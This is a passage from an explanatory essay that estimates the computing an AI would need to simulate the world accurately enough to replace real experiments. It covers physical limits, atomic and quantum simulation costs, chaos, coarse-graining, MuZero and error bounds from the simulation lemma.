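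Training may be the harder constraint. Running a model faster or in more copies doesn't increase the computing needed to train it, because developers train a model once and then copy it, but making the model larger does. By the formula 6ND, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, trained on 1,000 times as much text, takes a million times as much computing to train. A run a million times larger than Grok 4's would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP, which would occupy Colossus 2 at top speed for more than 5,000 years. At fivefold growth per year, training runs would reach that size in less than nine years, but growth has never been tested at anything like that scale.

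### How far can better algorithms lower the figure?

All these requirements fall as algorithms improve, because a more efficient program needs less computing to reach the same ability. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of a each year, a requirement of R today becomes R/a^t after t years. A threefold gain each year would cut it a thousandfold in a little over six years.

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, because the computing that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown only about 1.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing out the hardware improvement leaves a gain of roughly 6- to 600-fold per year.

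Some of this remainder has other causes, such as thinner profit margins and chips that move data faster. The hardware effect can be large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The top rate cannot last, because four years at 600-fold a year would cut the computing needed for a brain-equivalent to about 8,000 FLOP/s, which is hardly believable. At sixfold a year, the larger reference case would fall to 10^15 FLOP/s in about eight years.

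Training efficiency is harder to summarise in one number, because a model gets its abilities from several stages. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after the first stage. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. Thezvi attributes nearly all the progress in that period to post-training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. An efficiency estimate based only on text prediction would miss most of that progress.

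Human learning suggests that training could take much less computing. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, enough time to grow up and become an expert. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much. This comparison favors the brain, though, because it leaves out any computing attributed to the evolution that produced it.

### Energy per operation

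Physics also limits how many operations a computer can perform with a given amount of power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on about 20 watts, as the brain does, could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 if the computer uses today's circuit designs for multiplication.

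Present hardware is far from these limits. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that data center at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 4 × 10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation. At that rate, one brain-equivalent would draw about 430 watts, roughly 20 times as much as a brain, and a million would draw 430 megawatts. The 10^24 FLOP/s system in the table would draw 430 gigawatts, about 540 times San Diego's average demand as given in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

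An ideal 8-bit computer would use about 20 million times less energy per operation, and one with today's multiplication circuits about 200,000 times less. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers that found their energy efficiency improving about 1.34-fold per year. At that rate, a 200,000-fold gain would take about 42 years.

With a gigawatt of power, the limits allow roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s with today's multiplication circuits and 5 × 10^28 with ideal ones. These limits are not absolute, since Carlsmith notes that a computer could in theory perform arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, but nobody runs AI on such a machine. For conventional computers, the limits apply to any program, whether it is an AI or a simulation of the world around it.

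## How much computing would an exact simulation of the world need?

An AI with an exact simulator of the world would not need real experiments, because the simulated results would match the real ones. The simulator would have to obey the same physical limits as any other computer. For the largest simulations, those limits are enough to determine whether an exact simulation is possible, without guessing about future technology.

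### The whole universe

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics that ties speed to energy. A system with energy E can pass through at most

2E/(πħ)

distinguishable states per second, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd counts each change of state as one elementary operation, such as flipping a bit. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and only if all that energy went into computing.

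For the universe, the energy is the density of matter ρ, times c², times a volume of roughly c^3t^3, where c is the speed of light and t is the universe's age. Multiplying the resulting speed by the age gives

operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ ≈ 10^120

Lloyd also estimates that all the matter in the universe could store about 10^90 bits. The figure rises to 10^120 if gravity can store information too, though he warns that there is no complete quantum theory of gravity to check this against.

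These numbers are the upper limits on what any computer could have done so far, even one built from all the matter in the universe. According to Lloyd, they are also the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately, so a computer that replayed the history of the universe exactly would need the whole universe and all the time since it began. The largest known AI training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is about 90 orders of magnitude smaller than the number of operations required, even if each FLOP takes a thousand elementary operations.

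### One planet, and an argument about what to simulate

An exact copy of the Earth alone would be much cheaper, though still far out of reach. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated its cost in order to test the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our reality is a computer program. He used a formula for the most information that a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

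I = 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

He then worked out the least energy a computer running at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, would need to write that many bits once.

| Simulation | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy to write them once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 9 × 10^101 |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10^-35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.5 × 10^52 |
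| Earth, low detail | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 1.7 × 10^51 | 4 × 10^28 |

The observable universe contains about 3 × 10^71 joules, and the first simulation would need some 30 orders of magnitude more energy than that. The second would use up energy on the scale of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars, and about as much again for every time step.

The low-detail Earth includes only details that scientists have probed throughout the planet. High-energy neutrinos set this limit because they can pass through the Earth. Cosmic rays reveal details about 1,000 times finer, but only in the atmosphere. Writing the data once would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, which Vazza thinks an advanced civilisation might manage. Running the simulation would be much harder, because following such a neutrino takes about 2 × 10^31 time steps per simulated second. Even a microscopic black hole,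 which he treats as the fastest computer physics allows, would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (The paper gives the shorter time as 14 million years, but its figure of 4.2 × 10^13 seconds equals 1.3 million years.) Dividing the work among many processors would not help, because each would get only a share of the energy and run correspondingly slower.

Edge and Brown (2026) replied in the same journal with *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. In their own summary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that the three physical conclusions are probably correct, but object that the simulation hypothesis never required so much detail. They argue that a simulator would only have to give its inhabitants a convincing experience and could compute an electron when somebody looked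 for one. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, likewise writes that such critiques "miss the point", and his own, lower estimate of the computing needed leaves out most physical detail. The astrophysicist stood by his result on Mastodon (franco_vazza, 2026) and said that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

Another critic, Cannon (2025), suggests in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might reduce the energy needed. That is possible in principle, but the limit on operations per second would remain, and Cannon says that he did not carefully review Vazza's mathematics.

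None of these critics claims that anyone could run an exact simulation, so the dispute is about how much a simulator may leave out. Edge and Brown's answer is of limited use for testing an AI. A simulator that has to convince its inhabitants can make up any plausible detail, but one used to test a new drug has to get right what real molecules would do, even when several outcomes look equally plausible.

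Vazza probably asks for much more information than most tests need. His formula gives the most information that the Earth's mass and size allow, not the amount needed to describe the Earth as it is. Six 64-bit numbers are enough to record an atom's position and velocity. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so recording them all would take about 4 × 10^52 bits, some 22 orders of magnitude below his figure for full detail. He accepts that predicting large-scale patterns can take far less information than describing everything, and he has described the growth of the universe's web of galaxies with roughly 10^17 bits. But he doubts that an error-free simulation of every scale at once could use several orders of magnitude less information.

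### Counting atoms

Atoms are a more sensible place to stop than neutrinos, because chemistry, medicine and engineering rarely depend on anything smaller than atoms and their electrons. The simplest atomic simulation treats each atom as a ball that pushes and pulls on its neighbours. In every time step, the computer adds up the forces on each atom and moves it a tiny distance. Keeping pace with reality then takes

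C = N × f × k

where C is the computing required in FLOP/s, N is the number of atoms, f is the number of steps per simulated second, and k is the number of operations per atom in each step.

The fastest vibrations of atoms in molecules take about 10^-14 seconds. A step has to be several times shorter to follow them, so f is about 10^15. A reasonable range for k is 100 to 1,000. This is on the low side, since comparing an atom with 100 neighbours at 30 operations each would take 3,000.

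| System | Atoms | FLOP/s | Multiple of one brain-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small bacterium | 10^10 | 10^27 to 10^28 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Human cell | 10^14 | 10^31 to 10^32 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Human brain | 10^26 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 10^28 to 10^29 |
| Earth | 10^50 | 10^67 to 10^68 | 10^52 to 10^53 |

The last column compares each system with one brain-equivalent at the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The gaps are so large that a 100-fold error in that estimate would hardly matter. Even a million brain-equivalents would use at most a millionth of the computing needed to simulate the bacterium.

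Energy alone makes an exact simulation of the Earth infeasible. An ideal conventional computer for 8-bit arithmetic could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP/s per gigawatt, so the 10^67 FLOP/s needed would take the full output of about 500 billion billion Suns.

In the table's row for the brain, simulating every atom would take at least 28 orders of magnitude more computing than matching the brain's thinking, if the middle estimate is right. Nearly all the extra computing would go into the jostling of water and other molecules, most of which makes no difference to what the person thinks. An exact simulation cannot skip this work, because nobody can know in advance which atoms matter.

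Simulating the bacterium is closer to feasible. Running it in real time would take 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP/s, which is within the theoretical limit for one gigawatt but would require hardware vastly more efficient than today's. At its nominal top speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could do the arithmetic for one simulated second in roughly 4 to 40 days.

The steps also have to run one after another, because each needs the positions that the previous step produced. One simulated second takes 10^15 steps. A computer that finished a million steps per second, which is fast by present standards, would need about 32 years for them, however many chips it had. It would be hard for a large computer to go much faster, because the chips have to exchange results at every step and light travels only 300 metres in a millionth of a second. At a million steps per second, simulating a bacterium for one hour would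 take more than 100,000 years.

Small, brief events take much less computing to simulate. A protein surrounded by water might involve 100,000 atoms, and simulating it for a millionth of a second takes 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, as much as one brain-equivalent performs in 10 to 100 seconds. This is why chemists can use atomic simulations to study how a drug molecule sits in a protein, but not how a patient responds to the drug over a year.

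### Why exact quantum calculations cost far more

Treating atoms as balls is already an approximation. The forces between them come from formulas fitted to experiments or to more detailed calculations. The simplest formulas cannot simulate chemical bonds forming or breaking. Bonds depend on electrons, which obey quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. A computer has to store this wavefunction rather than one position for each electron. It cannot work out each electron separately, because electrons repel one another and what one does depends on where all the others are.

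Suppose a program divides space into a grid with K points in each of the three dimensions. The wavefunction of N electrons then consists of

K^(3N)

numbers. With 10 points per dimension, one electron needs 1,000 numbers, and two electrons need a million. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and needs 10^84 numbers, which is more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. With two more electrons, the total would reach 10^90 numbers, more than all the matter in the universe could store by Lloyd's estimate.

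Some of these numbers are duplicates, because electrons are interchangeable and a program doesn't have to store the same arrangement twice. Removing the duplicates, while allowing for the two directions in which each electron can spin, leaves about 10^63 numbers. That is still far too many to store, and the grid is far too coarse for accurate chemistry. Titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, has 76 electrons in the smallest repeating unit of its usual crystal form. That unit would need 10^228 numbers before duplicates are removed.

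A quantum computer could avoid this growth in storage. Its qubits can hold combinations of many states at once, so about 280 of them could represent the 10^84 numbers for salt. Bostrom cites quantum computers in his reply to two physicists who tried to show that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, although their work focused on the limits of one method, quantum Monte Carlo. But nobody could read out all 10^84 numbers, since each measurement yields at most 280 bits. The computer's operations would also still take energy and time, so it would be subject to limits like Lloyd's, which already assume the best performance that quantum mechanics allows. Quantum computers could therefore make small molecules much easier to simulate, but they would not make an exact simulation of Earth any more feasible.

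On ordinary computers, physicists use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. On the same coarse grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The theory would be exact with the right formula for how the electrons affect one another, but nobody knows that formula, so programs use approximate ones. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud. A more accurate method called GW calculates in more detail how the electrons in a material respond to one another.

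The computing work grows roughly as N^3 for standard LDA and N^4 for standard GW, where N is the number of electrons. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and if GW takes N times as long as LDA, the times are as follows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Programmers have found versions of both methods whose computing time grows more slowly for large systems, so these times mainly illustrate the effect of growth rates. Both methods need far less computing than one that scales as K^(3N), but even N^4 growth soon becomes impractical, since a speck of salt just visible to the naked eye contains more than 10^17 electrons.

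The approximations also reduce accuracy. A standard test is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which affects the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. LDA usually underestimates the gap, often by a factor of two. For silicon it gives about 0.5 electronvolts, while the measured value is close to 1.2. Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested GW on a range of crystals in 2006. The quicker version still got some gaps wrong by 20% or more. The full version was much more accurate, but was off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

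Diamond is a regular crystal of a single element, so an 8% error there is a bad sign for messier materials. A very capable AI might find better approximations, and nobody has proved how good they could become, but it would still have to find out which materials its method got wrong. For example, a neural network trained on LDA results can reproduce them much faster, but it also reproduces their errors unless it learns from better calculations or measurements as well.

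### The starting state and the limits of forecasting

Even with unlimited computing, a simulator needs information about the starting state of whatever it simulates. Lee made this point about wars, where the planner cannot see the other side's secret weapons, and it also applies to physics. The band gap of a particular lump of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which someone has to measure because no equation gives their values for that lump.

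The starting state of a simulation can be impossible to measure even when it is easy to store. The positions and velocities of the 10^10 atoms in a bacterium would fit on a 500-gigabyte hard drive, but no instrument can record them all at once in a living cell. Vazza notes that the best measurements of the Earth's interior, which use earthquake waves, show details only down to about 100 kilometres across.

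Small gaps in the starting data would not matter much if their effects stayed small. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the starting measurements, the error after time t is about

δ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some largest tolerable size Δ, which happens after the time

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon, T, grows with the logarithm of the precision, so each tenfold improvement in the measurements adds the same amount of time. If errors double every two days and the first measurements are 1,000 times more precise than the forecast needs to be, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Making the measurements another 1,000 times more precise extends it to about 40 days, and a further factor of 1,000 extends it to about 60.

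Real weather is harder to predict than this, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks.

More computing improves a forecast only until the program's rounding errors are smaller than the errors in the data. Carrying more digits takes fairly little extra computing, since the number needed grows only in proportion to how far ahead the forecast goes. But the extra digits help only if someone can measure the data that precisely.

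Air molecules are an extreme example. A slight change in the angle at which two molecules collide changes the directions in which they fly apart, so each collision magnifies a small error in position a few hundred times. If a simulator started with every position correct to within 10^-35 metres, far finer than any possible measurement, the errors would grow to the size of a molecule after about ten collisions, which take between one and two billionths of a second in ordinary air.

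Engineers can still predict air pressure very accurately without tracking individual molecules, because the errors average out. For the same reason, chaos is a weaker objection to testing AI in simulation than it first appears. A test of a new trading program needs a large sample of months that could have happened, with the right mix of calm months and crashes, rather than a forecast of next month's actual prices. Getting that mix right still requires data from the real market. Chaos is a bigger problem when the aim is to predict one particular outcome, such as how a specific war would end.

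### Can a computer simulate a world that contains it?

A complete simulation of the world would include the computer that runs it. This seems to create an infinite regress, because the simulated computer would be running its own simulation, which would contain another computer, and so on. The original computer would apparently have to be more powerful than itself.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a computer simulating the universe that contains it. The model divides the universe into the computer and its surroundings. If the surroundings start in state w and the computer, including its program, starts in state n, the state of the whole universe after a time t is g(t, w, n). The computer has to calculate g(t, w, n), but n includes the program doing the calculation. If the programmer adds a description of the program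 to the program itself, the program changes and the description is out of date.

Wolpert shows that the regress can be avoided in principle. He uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can work out its own complete text and then calculate with it. Short programs that print exactly their own code are simple examples. If the laws of a universe are computable, and the universe contains a computer that can run any program, then for every time t there is a starting program n* whose output is g(t, w, n*), whatever the surroundings are like.

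However, the proof relies on a delay between the moment being simulated and the moment the answer is ready. Suppose the computer takes an hour to calculate the state of the world ten minutes after the start. The answer correctly includes what the computer itself was doing at that moment, but it arrives 50 minutes after that moment, so running the test in simulation is no quicker than waiting to see what happens.

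No computer can always forecast its own behaviour in time. For example, a computer could be programmed to predict at noon whether its screen will be red or green at one o'clock, and then to show the other colour. Its prediction would be wrong however fast its processor was. An AI could run into a milder version of this problem if it predicted share prices and then traded on the prediction, because its trades would change the prices.

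Wolpert also assumes that the computer can add memory whenever it needs more, and deliberately sets aside whether our physics would permit such a machine. If a universe has a fixed, finite number of possible states, any part of it has fewer than the whole, so a computer inside it could not have a different record for each state the whole might be in. Even with enough memory, the computer would need the exact state of its surroundings as input, so the problem of measurement would remain.

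Most tests can avoid all this by leaving the computer out of the simulation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) notes that simulating a universe without the computer that runs the simulation involves no contradiction. An AI that tests a bridge design can ignore its own data centre, since the data centre does not affect how the steel bends. But it must account for the data centre when it tests a plan against rivals who watch what it does and run their own simulations.

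## How much detail does a useful simulation need?

The sceptic's fourth premise requires simulating only enough of the world to replace real tests. It doesn't require exact simulation, which nobody can do for anything much larger than a bacterium. The air over a wing has far more molecules than any computer could follow, yet engineers predict the wing's lift from a few million averaged values. This method, called coarse-graining, replaces many small parts with fewer large ones and simulates their average behaviour directly. How much detail it can leave out depends on what the test is meant to measure.

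### Filling in detail only where someone looks

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, made the best-known case that a convincing simulated world could require little computation. He estimated that simulating all of human history would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The product is actually about 10^34 to 10^37, but the tenfold difference doesn't affect his argument. At its top speed, the Colossus 2 data centre would need about 10,000 years to perform 10^33 operations and 10 million years to perform 10^36.

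Bostrom's estimate covers the brains but adds nothing for their surroundings, because the operator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress the distant stars, and fill in tiny details only when an inhabitant is about to look through a microscope. If an inhabitant notices a mistake, the operator can edit that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Like Edge and Brown's simulator, such a simulation might fool its inhabitants but could not be used to test a new drug.

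Bostrom made an exception for computers. Their users rely on microscopic events that nobody watches but whose results can be checked, so the simulation might have to follow every computer down to its individual logic elements. He thought that a civilisation with enormous computing power could easily do this. But the same reasoning applies to batteries, vaccines, DNA sequencers and anything else that turns microscopic events into measurable results. An AI would want to test many such things.

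In online debates about superintelligence, people have extended the idea from fooling observers to forecasting. They argue against simulating chaos exactly. A butterfly could in theory change the weather and so alter history, but following every butterfly would take a huge amount of computing and barely improve the forecast. It would be better to simulate people's minds in detail, treat the weather as random, and run the simulation many times to see the range of likely futures. Predicting what a computer will do doesn't require simulating its molecules either, since a copy of its software on another machine gives the same answers.

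Chip design, however, needs a detailed simulation. A graphics processor has billions of transistors, and one badly timed signal can make it fail. An average over the transistors would hide the fault, so engineers simulate the details of a chip before they build it, and then test the real chip as well. Debugging software also requires detail, because a single wrong instruction can crash an otherwise perfect program.

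Some people reply that a superintelligence would prove its designs correct instead of simulating them. One of them wrote a program of a few lines to add up a list of numbers, and offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that broke it. A reader immediately suggested a list that loops back on itself, which would keep the program running forever. Neither had run the program, so the reader found the flaw by reasoning instead of testing, but the programmer had also been confident in a proof that missed this case.

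Old video games give some idea of how much more computing power a more accurate simulation needs. *Simulation Inferences*, by Gwern, collects figures for emulators, programs that let a modern computer run games written for an old console. An early emulator of Nintendo's NES ran on a 25 MHz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and needed modified versions of the games. A much more accurate one uses 1,600 MHz. Emulators of the later SNES need 300 to 3,000 MHz, depending on their accuracy. A simulation of the 1972 game *Pong* that follows individual transistors produces at most ten frames per second on a 3,000 MHz processor, and would need roughly 15,000 MHz to match a television's frame rate. Newer processors do more in each cycle, so these clock speeds probably understate the difference.

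Programmers can sometimes reduce the computing a simulation needs without losing any accuracy. Hashlife, a program for simulating simple grids of cells, stores the results for patterns it has already worked out and reuses them when those patterns appear again. But this helps only when the simulated system repeats itself.

### Systems with no shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that for many systems, no method can find the outcome faster than going through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of black or white cells. At every step, a rule sets each cell's colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some quickly settle into a simple pattern, others produce what looks like random noise, and rule 110 can carry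 out any calculation a computer can.

No program can always predict a system like rule 110 faster than it runs. Rule 110 can imitate any program, including the predictor, so the predictor would have to be able to outrun itself. Wolfram conjectures that irreducibility is also common in nature. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he concludes that because of irreducibility, there will always be some scientific questions that AI can't answer. He adds that irreducible systems still have "pockets" of reducibility, features that take limited effort to predict.

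Coarse-graining is one way to look for these pockets. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried it on all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and searched for a new rule that would predict the blocks. Let A be the original rule, C the step that turns blocks into single cells, and B the new rule. If one step of B stands for T steps of A, the new rule works when

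C(A^T(x)) = B(C(x))

for every starting row x. In words, running the full system and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring the start and running the new system.

Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow the very simple rule 128, which correctly predicts how the larger black patches disappear. The researchers did not know whether they failed with the other 16 rules because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason.

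The count of 240 makes this result look more encouraging than it is. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible, and the easily predicted version found for it is trivial. It marks only blocks with the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so the coarse picture is blank after one step and stays blank. The prediction is always right but useless. An irreducible system can therefore have predictable features, but they may not be the ones anyone cares about. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient will survive, for example, cannot switch to a question that is easier to simulate.

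Machine learning doesn't remove the limit either. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It was usually right about simple patterns but only roughly right about complicated ones, and small errors grew as the prediction went on. The network was tiny by today's standards, and a larger one would probably do better. But if the automaton is irreducible, no network can always get the details right with less computation than running the rule.

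### Predicting only what affects the decision

An AI that has to choose between two plans does not need to know everything that would happen under each of them. It only needs to know which one would turn out better. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Its policy π is its way of choosing actions, and a value function v gives each situation a score for how good it is. One step of planning calculates

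(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [r + γv(s′)]

where s is the present situation, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models of the world are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same answer to this calculation.

They can disagree about everything else. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know the chance of rain, and a model that gets it right is good enough even if all its clouds have the wrong shape. But the same model may be useless to a pilot. As a model has to serve more policies and value functions, it has less freedom to be wrong. Grimm and colleagues prove that if there are S situations, A actions, m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different value functions, the number of quantities in the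 model that remain free is at most

S(SA − mk)

With 100 situations and 10 actions, an exact model contains 99,000 independent probabilities. If a model only has to work for 10 policies and 50 value functions, at most 50,000 quantities remain free. Increasing the number of value functions to 100 leaves none free, so only the exact model will work.

A simulator built for one fixed task can leave out many details, but one that must evaluate any possible AI on any possible task has to include everything. Self-improvement requires an amount of detail somewhere in between. The AI keeps changing its behaviour and taking on new tasks, but the real world has so many possible situations that even a very long list of tasks would not require the simulator to get most details right.

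Grimm and colleagues see value equivalence as the principle behind MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero planned with the real rules of the game, but MuZero learns how the game responds to its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, then uses them to predict the reward, the value of the position and the next moves to consider. It doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like. MuZero was superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and beat the previous best results on a collection of Atari video games.

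MuZero's model is less reliable than its playing record suggests. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined dozens of MuZero agents trained on three small games, comparing the rewards their models predicted with the rewards the agents would actually have received. The models were generally not accurate enough for evaluating a policy, and they became less accurate the more the policy differed from the one used to gather the training data. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search is weighted towards familiar moves, for which the model is more accurate.

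This is a serious weakness for an AI testing a radical redesign, because a radically different AI would do unfamiliar things. Better training might help. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's usual training method does not always lead to the correct model, even in theory, and proposes corrections. But no training method can teach a model how the world responds to actions that nobody has tried, unless those actions resemble ones that have been tried.

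### How errors add up over long tasks

A simulator can be very accurate at each step and still mislead an AI about a long task. A theorem called the simulation lemma gives an upper limit on the total error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives both the original 2002 version and a more exact one.

Suppose a task pays between 0 and 1 point at every step, and the simulator gets the payments right but misplaces a share ε of the probability. If ε is 0.001, it might put the chance of a breakdown at 5.0% when the true chance is 5.1%. Let H be the task's horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. (In terms of the discount γ, H is 1/(1−γ).) As a share of the highest possible score, the original lemma limits the error in a policy's simulated score to about

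ε × H

With an error of 0.001 per step, the bound on the score's error is 10% over 100 steps and 100% over 1,000. A bound of 100% is uninformative, because no score can be wrong by more than that.

Lobel and Parr noticed that the original lemma counts some errors more than once. If a simulated history has already gone wrong, it cannot go wrong all over again, but the old calculation lets the misplaced probability add up to more than the total. Their improved bound is about

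εH/(1 + εH)

The difference is small for short tasks and large for long ones. The last column in the table below shows how much worse than the best possible plan an AI might do if it picks the plan that scores highest in the simulator. It is twice the improved bound because the simulator may overrate the plan the AI picks and also underrate the best one.

| Horizon in steps | Original bound | Improved bound | Possible loss from picking a plan in the simulator |
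|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | 91% | 100% |

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches the improved bound, so no general bound can be lower. In everyday terms, the case is like a machine that earns one point per step for ever, and a simulator that is perfect except for a false 0.1% chance per step that the machine breaks down permanently. Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, the simulator gives the machine only half its true score.

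To keep the same guarantee, a task ten times as long needs a simulator with a tenth of the error per step. If a task lasts a year and has one step per minute, keeping the improved bound at 10% requires an error per step of about one in five million. This accuracy can take a lot of computing. In a three-dimensional grid simulation, dividing the grid spacing by ten usually requires 1,000 times as many points and ten times as many steps, so it takes 10,000 times as much computing. With the simplest methods, this reduces the error only tenfold. Better methods can achieve the same reduction with about 100 times the original computing.

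These are worst cases. Many errors cancel out or fade, as when a simulated driver drifts slightly and steers back. The lemma is a better guide when errors have permanent effects, such as bankruptcy or death. It also assumes that the simulator is equally accurate everywhere, which a learned one rarely is. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma with an added term for how much the tested policy differs from the one that gathered the data. This fits what He and colleagues found with MuZero.

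New measurements can remove part of a simulator's error. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error at each step into a response error and a state-displacement error. For example, a shop's simulator has a response error if it underestimates how many customers a price rise will drive away. After a few months, it also has a state-displacement error, because its predictions include customers who have already left. Counting the real customers corrects the state-displacement error but not the response error.

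### What scientific simulators leave out

In a simulation of turbulent air, for example, the computing work grows quickly with the level of detail. Engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number (Re), which is higher for fast flows around large objects and lower for thick fluids such as honey. As Re rises, the smallest eddies shrink relative to the object. A simulation that follows all of them needs about Re^(9/4) grid points and Re^(3/4) time steps, so the total work grows as Re^3. Doubling an aircraft's speed makes the calculation about eight times as long, and a model at a tenth of the scale takes a thousandth of the work.

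In 2000, the aerodynamicist Philippe Spalart estimated that simulating every eddy around a whole airliner would take 10^16 grid points and 50 million time steps, and would not be possible until about 2080. At 1,000 operations per point in each step, simulating perhaps a second or two of flight would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4's training. Engineers instead average over the eddies and use about 10 million points, which reduces the computing by a factor of tens of trillions. But they have to estimate the eddies' effect with formulas fitted to experiments, and those formulas are least reliable when the air separates from the wing, as it does in a stall.

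The table below compares this with three simulations that researchers have run. The computing figures are what each would need to run in real time. They are rough because they are calculated from the machines' top speed.

| System | Detail included | FLOP/s to keep pace | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air around an airliner | Every eddy | 10^26 to 10^27 | Molecules, the bending of the wings |
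| Global climate | Grid cells 1.25 km wide | 10^16 or less | Single clouds' inner structure, people's decisions |
| Minimal bacterial cell | Large molecules and their reactions | 10^15 to 10^16 | Atoms, the roles of genes nobody understands |
| Mouse cortex | About 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses | 10^19 | Learning, much of the brain's chemistry, the body |

The climate simulation ran in 2025 on 20,480 Nvidia chips in the German supercomputer JUPITER, and covered about 146 days of climate per day of computing. A group at the University of Illinois simulated the minimal cell, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Simulating its whole life cycle of about 105 minutes took several days on two GPUs. The mouse cortex simulation ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, also in 2025, and took about 32 seconds for each simulated second.

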